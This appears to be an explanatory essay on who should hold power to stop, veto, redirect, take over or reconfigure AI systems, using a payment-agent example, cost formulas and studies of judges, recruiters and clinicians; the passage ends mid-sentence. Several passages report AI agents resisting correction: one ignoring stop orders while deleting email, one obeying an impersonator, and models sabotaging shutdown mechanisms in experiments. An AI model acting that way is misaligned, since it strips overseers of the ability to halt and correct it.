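# Who should be allowed to override an AI system, and how to decide

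## What overriding an AI system means

An override is a human act that stops, refuses, redirects or replaces what an AI system is doing or has decided. A driver who brakes while the car is steering itself overrides it, as does a bank employee who rejects a loan decision made by software. Overrides have become a more pressing subject as AI agents have spread. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) describes these agents as systems that act independently in pursuit of complex goals with only limited human oversight. Their mistakes can do more than misinform a reader, because an agent with access to a bank account can send money. Companies and regulators commonly respond by assigning an overseer, a person who watches the system and overrides it when needed. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) still lists who is qualified for that job as an unanswered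 question.

In one invented but ordinary case, a furniture maker has given an AI agent access to its email, purchase orders and bank account so that it can pay suppliers. The agent queues a transfer of $480,000 to a timber merchant whose invoice is for $48,000. The bank will release the money in ten minutes. A junior clerk sees the amount on a screen and thinks it looks wrong. The purchasing manager, two floors up, knows what the company ordered. The IT administrator can cut the agent off from the bank but has never dealt with an invoice. The finance director is responsible for the accounts but is on a train. Who may stop the agent, who may correct it, and who should make the payment if the agent doesn't?

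Before it used the agent, the company would probably have split the work among several people, so that whoever ordered the timber could not also pay for it. Accountants and security engineers call this separation of duty, which means that no one person may hold or use two powers that together would allow serious harm. PYMNTS, in *How CFOs Are Building Approval Controls Finance Agents Can’t Break* (2026), points out that an agent with access to email, procurement and payments can undo decades of such controls by combining these powers under a single identity. In February 2026, a trading agent called Lobstar Wilde misread a social media user's request for a small donation and mistakenly sent its entire holding of one cryptocurrency, worth $441,000, according to the OECD's *AI Trading Bot Accidentally Transfers Entire Crypto Holdings Due to Misinterpretation* (2026). Blockchain transfers are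 irreversible, so an override would have had to happen before the transfer.

### Five kinds of override

The people at the furniture company could do five different things about the payment.

| Override | What the person does | In the payment case |
|---|---|---|
| Stop | Halts the system and leaves it in a safe state | The clerk suspends the agent, and no payments go out |
| Veto | Refuses one output or proposed action while the system keeps running | The purchasing manager rejects this transfer, and the agent goes on paying other bills |
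| Redirect | Gives the running system a new goal, route or instruction | The manager tells the agent to pay $48,000 instead |
| Takeover | Performs the task in place of the system | Someone in accounts makes the transfer by hand |
| Reconfigure | Changes the system's settings, limits or training so that it behaves differently afterwards | The administrator caps every future payment at $50,000 |

Stopping a system is easiest when the danger is obvious. The law professor Perez (2026), in *The Law of Stop*, takes the red button beside an escalator as the simplest case, because anyone can see the hazard and pressing the button requires neither expertise nor permission. Stopping can be harder when the system must halt "in a safe state". An abrupt halt at a chemical plant may cause the release it was meant to prevent, so trained operators shut the plant down in a set order. A payment agent may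 be more like the plant than the escalator. If it has marked a bill as paid but not yet sent the money, freezing it leaves the books wrong. *On the Regulatory Potential of User Interfaces for AI Agent Governance* (2025) raises the questions of whether an interrupted agent should abort at once or finish its current step, and how to undo its actions safely. Whoever presses the button ought to know whether the agent will abort or finish the step, and how its actions can be undone.

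A veto requires a judgement about one case and enough time to make it. The clerk's suspicion may be mistaken, since the merchant could have negotiated payment in advance for a year's timber. Blocking a correct payment would be a false override, meaning an override of a system that was acting correctly. Letting a wrong payment through would be a missed override. Making vetoes easier usually reduces missed overrides but increases false ones. To judge the payment, the clerk needs to know about timber and contracts, but hardly anything about AI. The system also has to wait for the clerk's answer. *Harnessing Embodied Agents* (2026), a design for controlling AI agents that act in the physical world, offers settings that range from human approval before execution, through approval only in high-risk situations, to review afterwards, when it is too late for a veto.

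To redirect a system, a person must know what it should do instead and be able to phrase the instruction so that the system carries it out correctly. Lobstar Wilde's error began with a misread request, and a hurried correction could be misread too. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) calls for developers to make it possible to redirect a system mid-task without ending the whole workflow.

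To take over from an AI system, a person must be able to do the job and know how far the system has got. Herrmann (2026), in *Intervenability as a Design Requirement for Autonomy and Oversight within Human-Centered AI*, gives the example of a driver who sees that her self-parking car is about to roll over the unprotected ground around a tree, and parks it herself. She can do this because she knows how to drive and can see the tree.

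Reconfiguring is a borderline case, and Herrmann excludes it from his definition. He treats an intervention as temporary, ending after a set time or a single case, after which the system resumes as before. In his example of an office coffee machine, turning the knob for one stronger cup is an intervention, while a turn that also changes everyone else's coffee is a reconfiguration. There is still good reason to count reconfiguring as an override, because a person who changes the payment limit decides many future payments at once, including some nobody has foreseen. The $50,000 cap would have caught the timber error, but it would also block the company's next large tax bill.

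Herrmann ranks interventions on six levels of mental effort, based on how much planning they need. Pausing the system or rejecting its output ranks lowest, followed by taking over or altering a single decision, then changing data or rules for the current case. The top levels cover changes whose effects appear only later or extend to other processes. He derived the ranking from a psychological theory of how people plan their actions and has not tested it by experiment. The ranking also considers only planning, which is one part of what an override demands. Takeover ranks second lowest because a practised driver can rely on routine, which someone who has never learned to drive doesn't have.

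### Ability, permission, competence and responsibility

Everyday talk of being "in control" of a system conflates ability, permission, competence and responsibility. Ability means that a working control exists and the person can reach it in time. Permission means that someone with authority has granted the person the right to use that control. Competence is knowing when to override and how to do it well. Responsibility means answering for the result, including the result of doing nothing. Gaube and colleagues make some of the same distinctions, separating an overseer's authority from the overseer's skill and willingness to act, and all of these from whether any useful intervention is available at that moment.

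In February 2026, Summer Yue, director of safety and alignment at Meta's superintelligence lab, had the permission and expertise to override an AI system but for some minutes lacked the ability. Krebs on Security (2026) reports that an AI assistant called OpenClaw began mass-deleting her email although she had told it to confirm before acting. She sent orders to stop from her phone, but it continued. The deletions ended only when she reached the computer that hosted the agent and killed its processes there, according to IBTimes UK's *Meta AI Director Runs to Mac Mini Like She's 'Defusing a Bomb'*. Perez distinguishes a language model, which produces only text, including requests to send or delete something, from the conventional program that carries out those requests. Yue's messages went to the model, which treated them as more text to respond to, while killing the processes shut down the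 program. An override that works on the program, by closing an account or cutting a connection, does not depend on how the model responds.

A person without permission may also be able to override a system. Perez recounts a documented case in which a stranger changed his display name to match that of an agent's owner and gave the agent orders. The agent shut itself down, deleted its files and handed over its administrative privileges.

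The case of Knight Capital, an American stockbroker, shows that people with the ability and permission to override a system also need competence. Knight's automated order router was not AI in today's sense, but its staff faced the same problem on 1 August 2012. A technician had failed to copy new code to one of eight servers, and that server began sending orders without registering that it had already filled them. Knight's technology staff tried to repair the system while it was still trading. SiliconANGLE (2013) reported that they removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working, which spread the fault to those servers too. Knight lost over $460 million on about 45 minutes of trades. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) found that the firm had no procedure for halting the router when it malfunctioned and none to guide employees through a serious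 incident.

Responsibility is the easiest of the four to assign on paper. In April 2024 Citigroup credited a customer's account with $81 trillion instead of $280. As far as the reports show, no AI was involved. A payments employee and a second official assigned to check the transaction both missed the error, and a third employee noticed it 90 minutes after it had posted (Fortune, 2025). The checker had the duty and presumably the power to refuse the transaction, but did not notice the mistake. An overseer who has the duty but no real means of acting is in a worse position. Gaube and colleagues warn that such arrangements create an illusion of control, and Perez borrows legal scholars' term for the person in that position, a "liability sponge".

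Someone other than the agent has to answer for the loss, because existing US law does not hold software legally responsible, as PYMNTS's *AI Agents Can Move Money, But They Can’t Pay for Their Mistakes* (2026) explains. EU law divides the duties between the provider, which supplies an AI system it developed or had developed, and the deployer, which uses the system under its own authority. The furniture maker is a deployer. The EU's AI Act requires that people be able to halt a high-risk system, but by Perez's reading it does not settle who may order the halt or on what evidence.

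It is harder to say how often each element is missing. Perez used two language models to code about 1,400 recorded incidents of AI harm and kept 1,213 for analysis. In roughly 80 percent of those, nobody stopped the system. Where a stop was feasible, the missing element in cases such as fraud and deepfakes was mostly authority, because somebody could have intervened but no one had a clear right to. With vehicles, robots and autonomous agents, it was mostly the technical means. The coding scheme looked only for those two gaps, so the figures give little indication of how many overrides failed because of a lack of competence.

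### Owners or qualified people

There are two competing answers to who should hold override power. One gives it to whoever owns or controls the system, and to anyone they choose. If the $480,000 goes out and never comes back, the furniture maker bears the loss, so it has a strong reason to choose its overseers carefully. This approach needs no outside examiner, and nobody has to look for a certificate with ten minutes left. Companies already use role-based access control, which grants computer permissions to roles such as "payments approver" and assigns people to those roles. If the approver is on a train that Friday, emergency access can give someone outside the role a logged, time-limited permission. Leaving the choice to owners also avoids creating a body that decides who is qualified and might use that power to exclude people with a legitimate claim.

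The rival answer is to give override power only to people who have shown they can use it. The best argument for this is that an override can itself do damage. Knight's owners had $460 million at stake, but that incentive did not produce a skilled response. Other investors were also affected, because in 37 stocks the price moved by more than ten percent while Knight's erroneous trades made up over half the volume. They traded at distorted prices and had no say in who operated Knight's system. But qualified people are scarce and may be absent when needed. A clerk who can see that a payment is wrong but must wait for someone with the right certificate is worse placed to act than the passenger beside the escalator.

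Real disputes mix the two. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, to bar foreign nationals from two of them. The company could not sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone, restoring full access by 1 July. Perez reports that Anthropic accepted that government should be able to block unsafe deployments and asked for a statutory process "grounded in technical facts". The company did not argue that ownership settled the matter, and its request concerned the competence of whoever gives the order.

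Anyone who wants to restrict overrides to competent people needs a way to identify them. This is usually a credential, which is a record from an authorised issuer that a person has demonstrated a specified competence. (Computer engineers also use the word for a password or digital key, which proves only that its holder is allowed in.) Credentials can be narrow, like a pilot's type rating, which covers one type of aircraft and is required in addition to a general licence. They may also be subject to a recent-practice rule, which lets people use a credential only if they have done the work within a set period. A credential is evidence of how someone performed in a test, and how well that predicts their performance at work depends on the test.

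A test would have to catch automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output despite evidence that should lead one to reject it. A clerk who has seen an agent pay four thousand invoices correctly has good reason to trust the next payment, and tends to trust it even when it is wrong. Some people make the opposite mistake and override a system that is right. Ben Green examined 41 policies requiring human oversight of algorithms and concluded, in Perez's summary, that they rely on a check people cannot perform. If training cannot change that, the finding counts against relying on qualified overseers as much as against relying on owners.

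Both answers assume that the system will yield. Researchers call this disposition corrigibility. A corrigible AI system accepts correction, including shutdown, from the people responsible for it, who are normally among its principals, the persons or organisations whose instructions it is meant to follow. Corrigibility is not guaranteed. In experiments by Schlatter and colleagues, which Perez describes, some models sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in up to 97 percent of runs to finish a task, even when explicitly told to allow the shutdown. The set-ups were artificial, and a benchmark of realistic, harmless scenarios found resistance to shutdown of about 16 percent. The agent that obeyed a stranger using someone else's name had the opposite fault. It accepted correction readily but could not reliably tell who its principals were.

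## Which override powers need a qualified person

Requiring a credential for an override should reduce bad overrides, but it also reduces the number of people who can act. Whether the requirement is worthwhile depends largely on how much harm a mistaken override would do. The harm from wrongly pausing a payment agent is very different from the harm from wrongly doing its job by hand, so a company has to decide about each power separately.

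The value of letting a person hold a power is:

(errors caught × cost of an error) − (false overrides × cost of a false override)

If the result is positive, the company does better with that person holding the power than with nobody holding it. *Human versus automation in responding to failures* (Sheridan and Parasuraman, 2000) uses the same reasoning to decide whether a person or a machine should watch for failures. Its criterion requires each candidate's rate of misses and false alarms, the gains from right decisions and losses from wrong ones, and the probability of a failure. Here the candidates are a trained and an untrained person. The calculation needs no separate term for missed overrides, because an error the overseer misses does the same damage as it would with nobody watching.

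### A worked example

The figures in this example are invented. An agent takes 10,000 actions, of which 100 are wrong, and each wrong action costs $5,000. A trained overseer catches 80% of the wrong actions and wrongly overrides 1% of the 9,900 good ones. An untrained overseer catches 50% and wrongly overrides 5%. A false stop costs $50, because someone has to check the agent and restart it. A false takeover costs $2,000, because a person does by hand, and perhaps badly, what the agent was doing correctly.

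| | Trained overseer | Untrained overseer |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong actions caught | 80 | 50 |
| Loss avoided | $400,000 | $250,000 |
| Good actions overridden | 99 | 495 |
| Cost of false stops, at $50 each | $4,950 | $24,750 |
| Value of the power to stop | $395,050 | $225,250 |
| Cost of false takeovers, at $2,000 each | $198,000 | $990,000 |
| Value of the power to take over | $202,000 | −$740,000 |

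Both people should be able to stop the agent, but only the trained one should take over from it. The trained overseer's advantage at stopping the agent is worth $169,800, which is a reason to pay for training but not to forbid everyone else from stopping it.

Giving someone the override power is worthwhile only if a false override costs less than the loss that person avoids divided by their number of false overrides. That limit is about $505 for the untrained overseer and about $4,040 for the trained one. If a false override costs less than $505, either may hold the power. If it costs between $505 and $4,040, only the trained person should. If it costs more than $4,040, nobody should override this agent on personal judgement alone, and the company has to find better overseers or make false overrides cheaper.

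The furniture maker from the opening example can use the same limits to assign the other powers, if its agent and staff resemble the invented ones. Mistakenly vetoing a correct payment usually costs a phone call and perhaps a late fee, so the junior clerk can have that power. A mistaken redirect can cost more. If the $480,000 really was an agreed advance for a year's timber, an instruction to pay $48,000 instead breaks a contract, so the company should leave redirects to someone who knows what it ordered. A mistake in reconfiguring can affect many payments. If a badly chosen payment cap blocks forty correct payments and each block costs $50, the company loses $2,000, as much as a false takeover costs, and it keeps losing money until somebody notices.

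The table's figures are for an overseer working alone. If a trained overseer is already on duty and the company also lets an untrained colleague stop the agent, the colleague helps only by catching some of the 20 errors the trained overseer misses, and causes about 490 more false stops, which cost about $24,500. If their mistakes are unrelated, the colleague catches ten of the 20, saving $50,000, and the open rule still pays. If both tend to overlook the same errors, the rule may lose money, because the colleague has to catch at least five to cover the cost. Opening the stop to more people works best when they notice different things, for example when a clerk looks at the amount and a manager remembers the order.

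The answer also depends on how good the agent is. If it improves until only 10 of its 10,000 actions are wrong, and nothing else changes, the untrained overseer's power to stop it is worth just $25, and the trained overseer's power to take over now loses $159,800. If a company set its rules for last year's agent, its qualified staff may now intervene too readily.

A person's catch rate and false-override rate can also change with the stakes. *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation* (2018) draws on signal detection theory, which describes how people tell a real signal from noise. In that theory, the best threshold for responding depends on the values attached to hits, misses, false alarms and correct rejections. An overseer who knows that a false stop costs $50 should stop the agent on a faint suspicion, but should want much stronger evidence before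 a $2,000 takeover. For simplicity, the example uses one pair of rates for both powers, but a real calculation needs rates measured separately for each.

People also change their behaviour when they know that somebody may correct them. *Human Responses to Algorithmic Correction* (2024) examined tennis, where a machine corrects a person: the Hawk-Eye camera system reviews umpires' line calls. When mistaken "in" and "out" calls were weighted equally, the estimated benefit of review was 3.68 fewer errors per 100 calls if umpires' behaviour was assumed not to change, and 4.86 fewer if their reactions were included. But when a mistaken "in" call was counted as more than about four times as bad as a mistaken "out" call, ignoring the umpires' reactions overstated the benefit. Error rates measured before a company grants override powers may therefore be too high or too low afterwards.

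Even a correct takeover interrupts the person's other work and makes them pick up a task midway. *Principled Authority Switching for Shared Autonomy in Human-Robot Teams* (2026) models this disruption as a switching cost. It represents the human's inclination to intervene as a probability, and derives a threshold below which an override isn't worth the switching cost. In the simplest case, the threshold depends only on the ratio of the human's switching cost to the machine's, whatever the robot is doing. When the human's is much larger, only a highly engaged person should take over. A credential doesn't make someone engaged, so a qualified accountant who has been in meetings all morning may still be a poor choice to finish a half-completed payment run.

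### When the qualified person is absent

The figures so far apply when a trained overseer is always on duty. If only trained people may stop the agent, and one is on duty for a fraction *a* of the time, the rule is worth *a* × $395,050. Letting untrained staff stop the agent at all times is worth $225,250. The two are equal when *a* is about 0.57, so below that the rule is worth less than having no trained overseers and letting anyone stop the agent.

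For an agent that runs day and night, 57% of the week is about 96 hours, which is more than two full-time jobs. One trained person working 40 hours covers 24% of the week, and at that coverage the credential rule is worth about $94,000. This figure assumes errors arrive evenly around the clock, so it overstates the rule's value if the agent does its riskiest work overnight.

A company can combine the two rules by using the trained person during those 40 hours and letting untrained staff stop the agent the rest of the time, which is worth about $265,700. In this example, the mixed rule beats the credential rule alone at every staffing level short of full coverage. Emergency access can serve a similar purpose in software.

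The availability argument fails for takeovers, because even when the expert is absent, having no one take over is $740,000 better than letting the untrained overseer do it. When no qualified person can be found, the right fallback is to stop this agent and wait.

Qualified overseers may also be too busy to review everything that needs review. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026), a study of errors in AI agents that carry out long tasks, treats oversight capacity as depending on reviewers' workload and the evidence they have. It cites a comparison of two systems whose accuracy without human help differed by only 0.3 percentage points. To reach the same 76% reliability target, one needed human review of 39.2% of its work and the other 29.6%. Over 10,000 actions, at an assumed two minutes per review, that is about 131 hours against 99. A company that bought the first system but staffed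 for the second would be about 32 hours short, leaving actions waiting for review even with trained overseers on duty.

### Where anyone may stop the work

Several industries let anyone stop work but restrict what happens next. In the eCFR, the online edition of US federal regulations, the rules for offshore oil and gas facilities require operators to give "all personnel" the responsibility and authority to stop work that creates an imminent risk of death, serious injury or significant environmental harm, without fear of reprisal. Anyone told to stop must comply at once. The person in charge of the work must ensure that it stops in an orderly and safe manner, and work can resume only when the individual with "ultimate work authority" decides that the danger has passed.

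The European Union's Machinery Regulation makes a similar division for factory machinery. It requires emergency stops to be clearly visible, quickly accessible and available at all times, whatever mode the machine is in, and it exempts them from the rule that the selected mode overrides all others. Releasing the stop must only permit a restart, never cause one. Manufacturers may restrict certain functions to certain categories of operator, so a machine can reserve some controls for specialists and still let anyone nearby stop it.

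The cord above Toyota's assembly line is the best-known open stop, but many descriptions omit that pulling it calls a supervisor before the line stops. Lean Blog's *What Toyota's 1992 Booklet Says About Stopping the Line* (2026) reproduces the company's account. Any worker on the line who notices an abnormality pulls a rope or presses a button, which lights a numbered lamp and calls a supervisor. The line keeps moving until it reaches the next "fixed position", the end of one complete job. Toyota UK's *Andon*, an official guide to the signalling system, confirms in a reply to a reader that the line stops only if the team leader cannot resolve the problem in the time available.

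With this design, a mistaken pull usually takes a minute of a supervisor's time instead of halting the factory. In 2007 the BBC reported that workers at Toyota's plant in Georgetown, Kentucky, pulled the cord about 2,000 times a week, a rate that would have been hard to sustain if each pull had stopped production. At a new Ford truck plant in Dearborn, Michigan, workers pulled theirs twice a week, according to Lean Blog's *Did Ford’s Andon Cord Problem Ever Get Fixed?* (2026). The two workforces had the same formal power but used it at rates about a thousand times apart. The counts don't include how many pulls found a real fault, so they can't show which plant caught more errors.

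The BBC attributed the gap to generations of mistrust between workers and management. Mark Graban, who writes Lean Blog, offers an explanation that fits the formula well. A worker who pulls the cord faces personal consequences immediately, while the harm from a missed defect comes later and isn't traced to anyone in particular. An override can be worth $5,000 to the company and still leave the person who makes it worse off. The offshore ban on reprisals addresses that mismatch, as does a supervisor who responds without annoyance.

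These practices support open stops, but they are weaker evidence for letting completely untrained people use them. Toyota UK justifies the cord by describing every employee as an expert in their own field, and an assembly worker does know what a badly fitted door looks like. The offshore rules in the eCFR require training in the stop procedure for all new personnel and a review of the procedure at safety meetings. Both cases suggest brief instruction for everyone who works near the system, which is far cheaper than a credential and excludes nobody on site. The furniture maker could spend twenty minutes showing each accounts employee where the agent's pause control is and what happens to a half-sent payment.

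### Where stopping is dangerous

The $50 figure for a false stop holds only if the system has somewhere safe to stop, which a driverless car in the middle lane of a motorway does not. ISO's *Intelligent transport systems — Minimal risk manoeuvre (MRM) for automated driving* (2024) sets requirements for the manoeuvres an automated vehicle uses to bring itself to a low-risk state. The two simplest it covers are a straight stop and a stop within the lane. Either may be the best response to a serious failure, but a false alarm that stops a working car in fast traffic creates a new danger.

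When stopping itself does harm, the formula needs a small change. Let *S* be the harm in dollars done by any stop, right or wrong. Each error caught then saves $5,000 − *S*, and each false stop costs *S*. With the invented figures, the untrained overseer's power to stop is worth having only while *S* is below about $459, and the trained overseer's only while *S* is below about $2,235. At *S* = $1,000, the trained person's power is worth $221,000 and the untrained person's is worth −$295,000, so stopping becomes a power for qualified people even though neither overseer's skill has changed.

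Transport engineers have often preferred to change what an override button does rather than restrict who can press it. European Union rules for fully automated vehicles require a way for occupants to request a stop. The vehicle then slows, normally at no more than 4 metres per second squared, and stops in the safest possible place given the traffic and the road. It may set off again only after the system's own checks or a human operator confirm that the cause of the stop has gone. Because the vehicle selects where to stop, the passenger needs to know only that something is wrong.

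Railways give that choice to the driver. BSI's *Railway applications. Passenger alarm system. System requirements for mainline rail* describes an alarm that passengers can use to alert the driver, who may then keep the train moving or stop it at a safe location. Railway News' *Europe’s Smart Rail Alarms* gives a tunnel as an example of where the driver may override the automatic braking. If the driver doesn't acknowledge the alarm, the train stops automatically. This handles the availability problem because the decision belongs to the qualified person, but the passenger's request still takes effect if no qualified person responds. Toyota's cord works in much the same way.

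A payment agent could use the same arrangement. If the clerk pressed the button, the agent would hold the transfer and alert the purchasing manager, who could release it. Without a reply, the transfer would stay on hold. The default should be whichever outcome does less harm, though. For a bank transfer, that is usually waiting, but for a machine someone's life depends on, it may be to keep running.

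Stopping an AI system requires a qualified person when whoever stops it must take over its work. If software adjusts a ventilator for a patient who cannot breathe unaided, a nurse who switches the whole machine off must at once ventilate the patient by hand. A visitor who sees something alarming should therefore be able to summon staff immediately but not to cut the power. Designers can still provide a stop that more people can use safely by separating the functions. A control that freezes the software's adjustments but leaves the ventilator running on settings a clinician has approved could be open to every nurse on the ward, provided those settings remain safe until a specialist arrives. The European Union's Machinery Regulation allows for the general problem by exempting machinery from the emergency-stop requirement where such a device would not lessen the risk.

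Designers can also reduce the harm from a bad takeover. The European Union's driverless-vehicle rules limit manual driving after such a stop to 6 kilometres an hour in a fully automated vehicle, and the system must keep detecting obstacles and helping the driver to brake unless it has failed. A vehicle that people can drive manually at higher speeds falls into a separate category. A clumsy driver can do much less damage at walking pace, so the case for a demanding credential is weaker.

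### Reversibility, time pressure and misuse

An average cost doesn't show whether anyone can undo the damage. A ten-minute hold on a correct payment ends when someone releases it, but a mistaken takeover that sends money to the wrong account may be permanent. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* distinguishes restoring a system from undoing the effects it has already had outside. An administrator can return the furniture maker's agent to its state at nine o'clock, but the timber merchant will still have the $480,000. Anyone judging whether an override is reversible should therefore check the bank account and the supplier as well as the software.

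The formula also handles irreversible harm poorly. It treats one hundred losses of $5,000 and a single loss of $500,000 as equal, but the single loss might close the business. Sheridan and Parasuraman discuss criteria other than expected value for such decisions. A cautious company might consider the worst plausible result of each power, and require a credential or two people's agreement for any override that could ruin the company or kill someone, even where the average result looks favourable. The same caution is a reason to let more people stop the agent when its own actions are irreversible and stopping is safe, because an unnecessary stop only causes a delay, while the harm from a missed stop can't be repaired.

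The trained overseer who catches 80% of errors can't help if the bank releases the money in ten minutes and the overseer needs fifteen to reach a screen. Overseers should therefore be compared by the share of errors they would catch before the deadline, and a mediocre one in the room can catch more than an excellent one who is away. Short deadlines favour letting many people stop the system or veto its decisions, since both require only a suspicion that something is wrong. They are a poor reason to let many people take over the system or reconfigure it. Knight Capital's hurried repair, for example, made its losses worse. Where a stop is safe, its main benefit in a hurry is that it gives someone better qualified time to arrive.

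The formula assumes that false overrides are honest mistakes, such as a confused clerk stopping the agent at a random moment, which costs about $50. Deliberate misuse breaks this assumption because a saboteur waits for the moment when a halt does most harm. If a well-timed stop could cost $50,000, five of them would wipe out the $225,250 gain from open access. The number of people who can reach the control therefore matters as much as their skill. Only people in the building can press a red button on a factory wall, and their colleagues can see them do it, but anyone in the world can stop an agent that accepts the command from any email address.

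Requiring a credential does little to stop a skilled saboteur, because a credential isn't evidence of motive. Other safeguards work better. The European Union's Machinery Regulation requires control systems to withstand reasonably foreseeable malicious attempts by third parties and to keep evidence of interventions in their software. A company can record who pressed the stop button and require someone else to restart the system. Takeover and reconfiguration are more dangerous because a dishonest employee can use them to steal as well as to disrupt. For these powers, the furniture maker may want a second person's approval even when the first is fully qualified, keeping the separation of duty it had before it used the agent.

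## Whether expertise makes people better at overriding

The trained overseer in the worked example was assumed to catch more errors and make fewer false overrides than the untrained one. A company that reserves takeovers for experts assumes the same of real people. Economists and medical researchers have measured the results when judges, recruiters and doctors overrule software, and many did worse than the software would have done alone.

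Expertise can mean several things here. Subject expertise is knowledge of the work, such as the purchasing manager's knowledge of timber contracts. Knowledge of the system means knowing how this particular agent behaves, for example that it misreads amounts when an invoice uses a comma as the decimal mark. Skill at spotting errors means being able to find the one wrong payment in a long run of correct ones. A person can have any of these without the others, and professional qualifications mostly certify subject expertise.

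### Judges who overrule a risk score

Bail hearings offer some of the most detailed evidence. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, examined 37,855 cases that 62 judges decided in a large mid-Atlantic US city between October 2016 and March 2020. An algorithm added up points for factors such as each defendant's age and previous convictions, estimated the risk of a missed court date or a new arrest before trial, and recommended release or detention. Judges could overrule it for any reason. They detained 12% of the defendants it recommended releasing and released 54% of those it recommended detaining.

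Such overrides are hard to evaluate. A strict judge will see fewer missed court dates and new arrests simply because she releases fewer people, so Angelova and colleagues compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate. If a judge released 80 of every 100 defendants, they asked how many of the 80 with the lowest risk scores would have missed court or been arrested again. The judge had detained some of those 80, and nobody can observe what they would have done if released. But the court's rota assigned judges to cases more or less at random, so the judges saw similar defendants. The researchers could therefore estimate how everyone below a given score would behave by looking at judges who released nearly all of them and extrapolating from the pattern across all the judges.

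Among the defendants the judges released, 15.9% missed court or faced a new arrest. Choosing whom to release at random would have produced an estimated 14.7%, and following the algorithm at the judges' own release rates about 13.5%. By this measure, 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm and 69% did worse than random choice, with standard errors of about 6 and 14 percentage points. The other 10% were both more accurate than the algorithm and fairer between white and non-white defendants. The 90% figure makes the gap look larger than it was, since the algorithm improved on random choice by little more than one percentage point. Pretrial misconduct is hard to predict, and a more sophisticated machine-learning model did about as well as the city's points system.

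Almost nothing in a judge's background predicted who performed better. Years of experience made no detectable difference, nor did a law degree, a past career as a prosecutor, political affiliation, gender or race. The one exception was that former police officers were about 25 percentage points less likely to be in the better group. The better judges overrode about as often as the others.

The better and weaker judges differed in how they used facts the algorithm ignored. All the judges received the same kind of report, with the charges, the defendant's address and any aggravating factors a pretrial officer had noted. The weaker judges gave too much weight to an out-of-state address and too little to the aggravating factors. They also overreacted when another defendant was arrested for a serious violent offence while on release, detaining more low-risk people with no detectable gain in accuracy.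 In a survey about setting monetary bail, the weaker judges attached far more importance to demographic factors such as race, while the better judges stressed mental health, substance abuse and financial resources.

The differences between judges also lasted. Angelova and colleagues compared performance in the first and second halves of each judge's cases and found a correlation of 0.64 after allowing for statistical noise. A judge's record therefore helps predict the quality of that judge's future overrides, although *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on AI in the courts, points out that 62 judges is a small sample.

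Public pressure did not substitute for skill in judges' pretrial decisions. *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2024) found that judges facing re-election were much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants just before the vote. They returned to their usual habits soon afterwards, and pretrial misconduct hardly changed. The case for letting owners choose their own overseers relies on incentives, but here a strong personal incentive changed how often judges overrode the algorithm without noticeably improving their decisions.

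### Recruiters who overrule a test

Recruiters also tended to do worse when they overruled a score. *Discretion in Hiring* (Hoffman, Kahn and Li, 2015) followed 15 firms that hired people for low-skilled service jobs, such as data entry or call-centre work. An online test rated each applicant green, yellow or red, but the firms' 445 hiring managers could still choose whomever they preferred. Hoffman and colleagues judged the choices mainly by how long the new workers stayed, because the firms paid for weeks of training and half of the workers who left did so within 99 days. Introducing the test lengthened stays by about 25%.

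They counted an exception whenever a manager hired a yellow applicant and left a green one unhired, or hired a red applicant and left a yellow or green one unhired. They then divided the count by the largest number of exceptions possible with that pool of applicants. This exception rate averaged 22%. Managers whose rate was one standard deviation higher, or about ten percentage points, hired people who stayed in the job for about 6% less time. At locations with an exception rate one standard deviation above average, more than half the benefit of introducing the test disappeared.

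A manager might make many exceptions for a good reason, such as a month in which the green applicants were unusually weak. To check, Hoffman and colleagues looked at applicants whom managers passed over but hired later. The greens among them stayed about 14% longer than the reds hired ahead of them, and about 4% longer than the yellows, though the second estimate is noisy. Workers hired as exceptions didn't work faster either, at least among the quarter of hires with productivity data.

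The data covered hires but not job offers, so a recruiter whose green applicants all declined looks like one who ignored the test. That problem probably doesn't explain the result, which held in pools with at least as many green applicants as jobs. Hoffman and colleagues did not estimate what share of recruiters beat the test, so we can't compare that share with the 10% of judges. Recruiters who overrode more did worse, but the same wasn't true of judges, so a company can't rank its overseers by how often they step in. The recruiters had little chance to learn from their mistakes, because they generally didn't supervise the people they hired.

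Ben Green, who examined the 41 oversight policies, concluded from the accumulated evidence in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021) that people's judgements about when to depart from an algorithm are "typically incorrect". The bail results support his conclusion for the typical judge but not for the best judges.

### Doctors and wrong advice

In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (2026; earlier version 2023), Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues tested professional radiologists, who should be well placed to overrule an AI because they can read the same image themselves. AI predictions did not improve the radiologists' performance on average, but contextual information that the AI lacked did. The radiologists gave the AI's predictions too little weight and treated the AI's reading and their own as independent evidence.

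Suppose a radiologist sees a shadow on a chest X-ray that multiplies the odds of pneumonia by four, and the AI's reading also multiplies them by four. If the two findings were independent, together they would multiply the odds by sixteen. But if the AI is reacting to the same shadow, its agreement adds little, and the right multiplier may be close to four. A radiologist who wrongly treats the findings as independent becomes too confident when the AI agrees. Giving the AI's reading too little weight is harmful when the AI disagrees and is right.

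Agarwal and colleagues conclude that unless radiologists can unlearn these mistakes, each case should go either to a human alone or to the AI alone, and only rarely to a human with AI help. Nobody could then override the AI on the cases it handles, so this approach depends on assigning cases well in the first place.

In other experiments doctors trusted the AI too much. Forty clinicians in China checked the same 200 knee MRI scans for a ruptured anterior cruciate ligament twice, at least two weeks apart, once with AI advice and once without. AI advice raised their accuracy from 87.2% to 96.4%. Of the 290 errors they made with it, 132 (45.5%) were cases where a clinician was right without AI advice but gave a wrong answer after seeing a wrong AI diagnosis. The researchers classed all 132 as automation bias.

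That percentage is not the chance that a doctor will follow bad advice. The AI was wrong in about 9% of the readings. On those scans, the clinicians were right 77% of the time unaided and 67% of the time after seeing the wrong diagnosis. When the AI was right, their final answer was wrong in less than 1% of readings. In the worked example's terms, their catch rate was about 67% and their false-override rate was below 1%. Some of the 132 reversals would probably have happened without any AI, because people who read a scan twice don't always give the same answer. In about 64 readings, clinicians moved from a wrong answer to the right one even though the AI was wrong.

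The clinicians fell into three groups:

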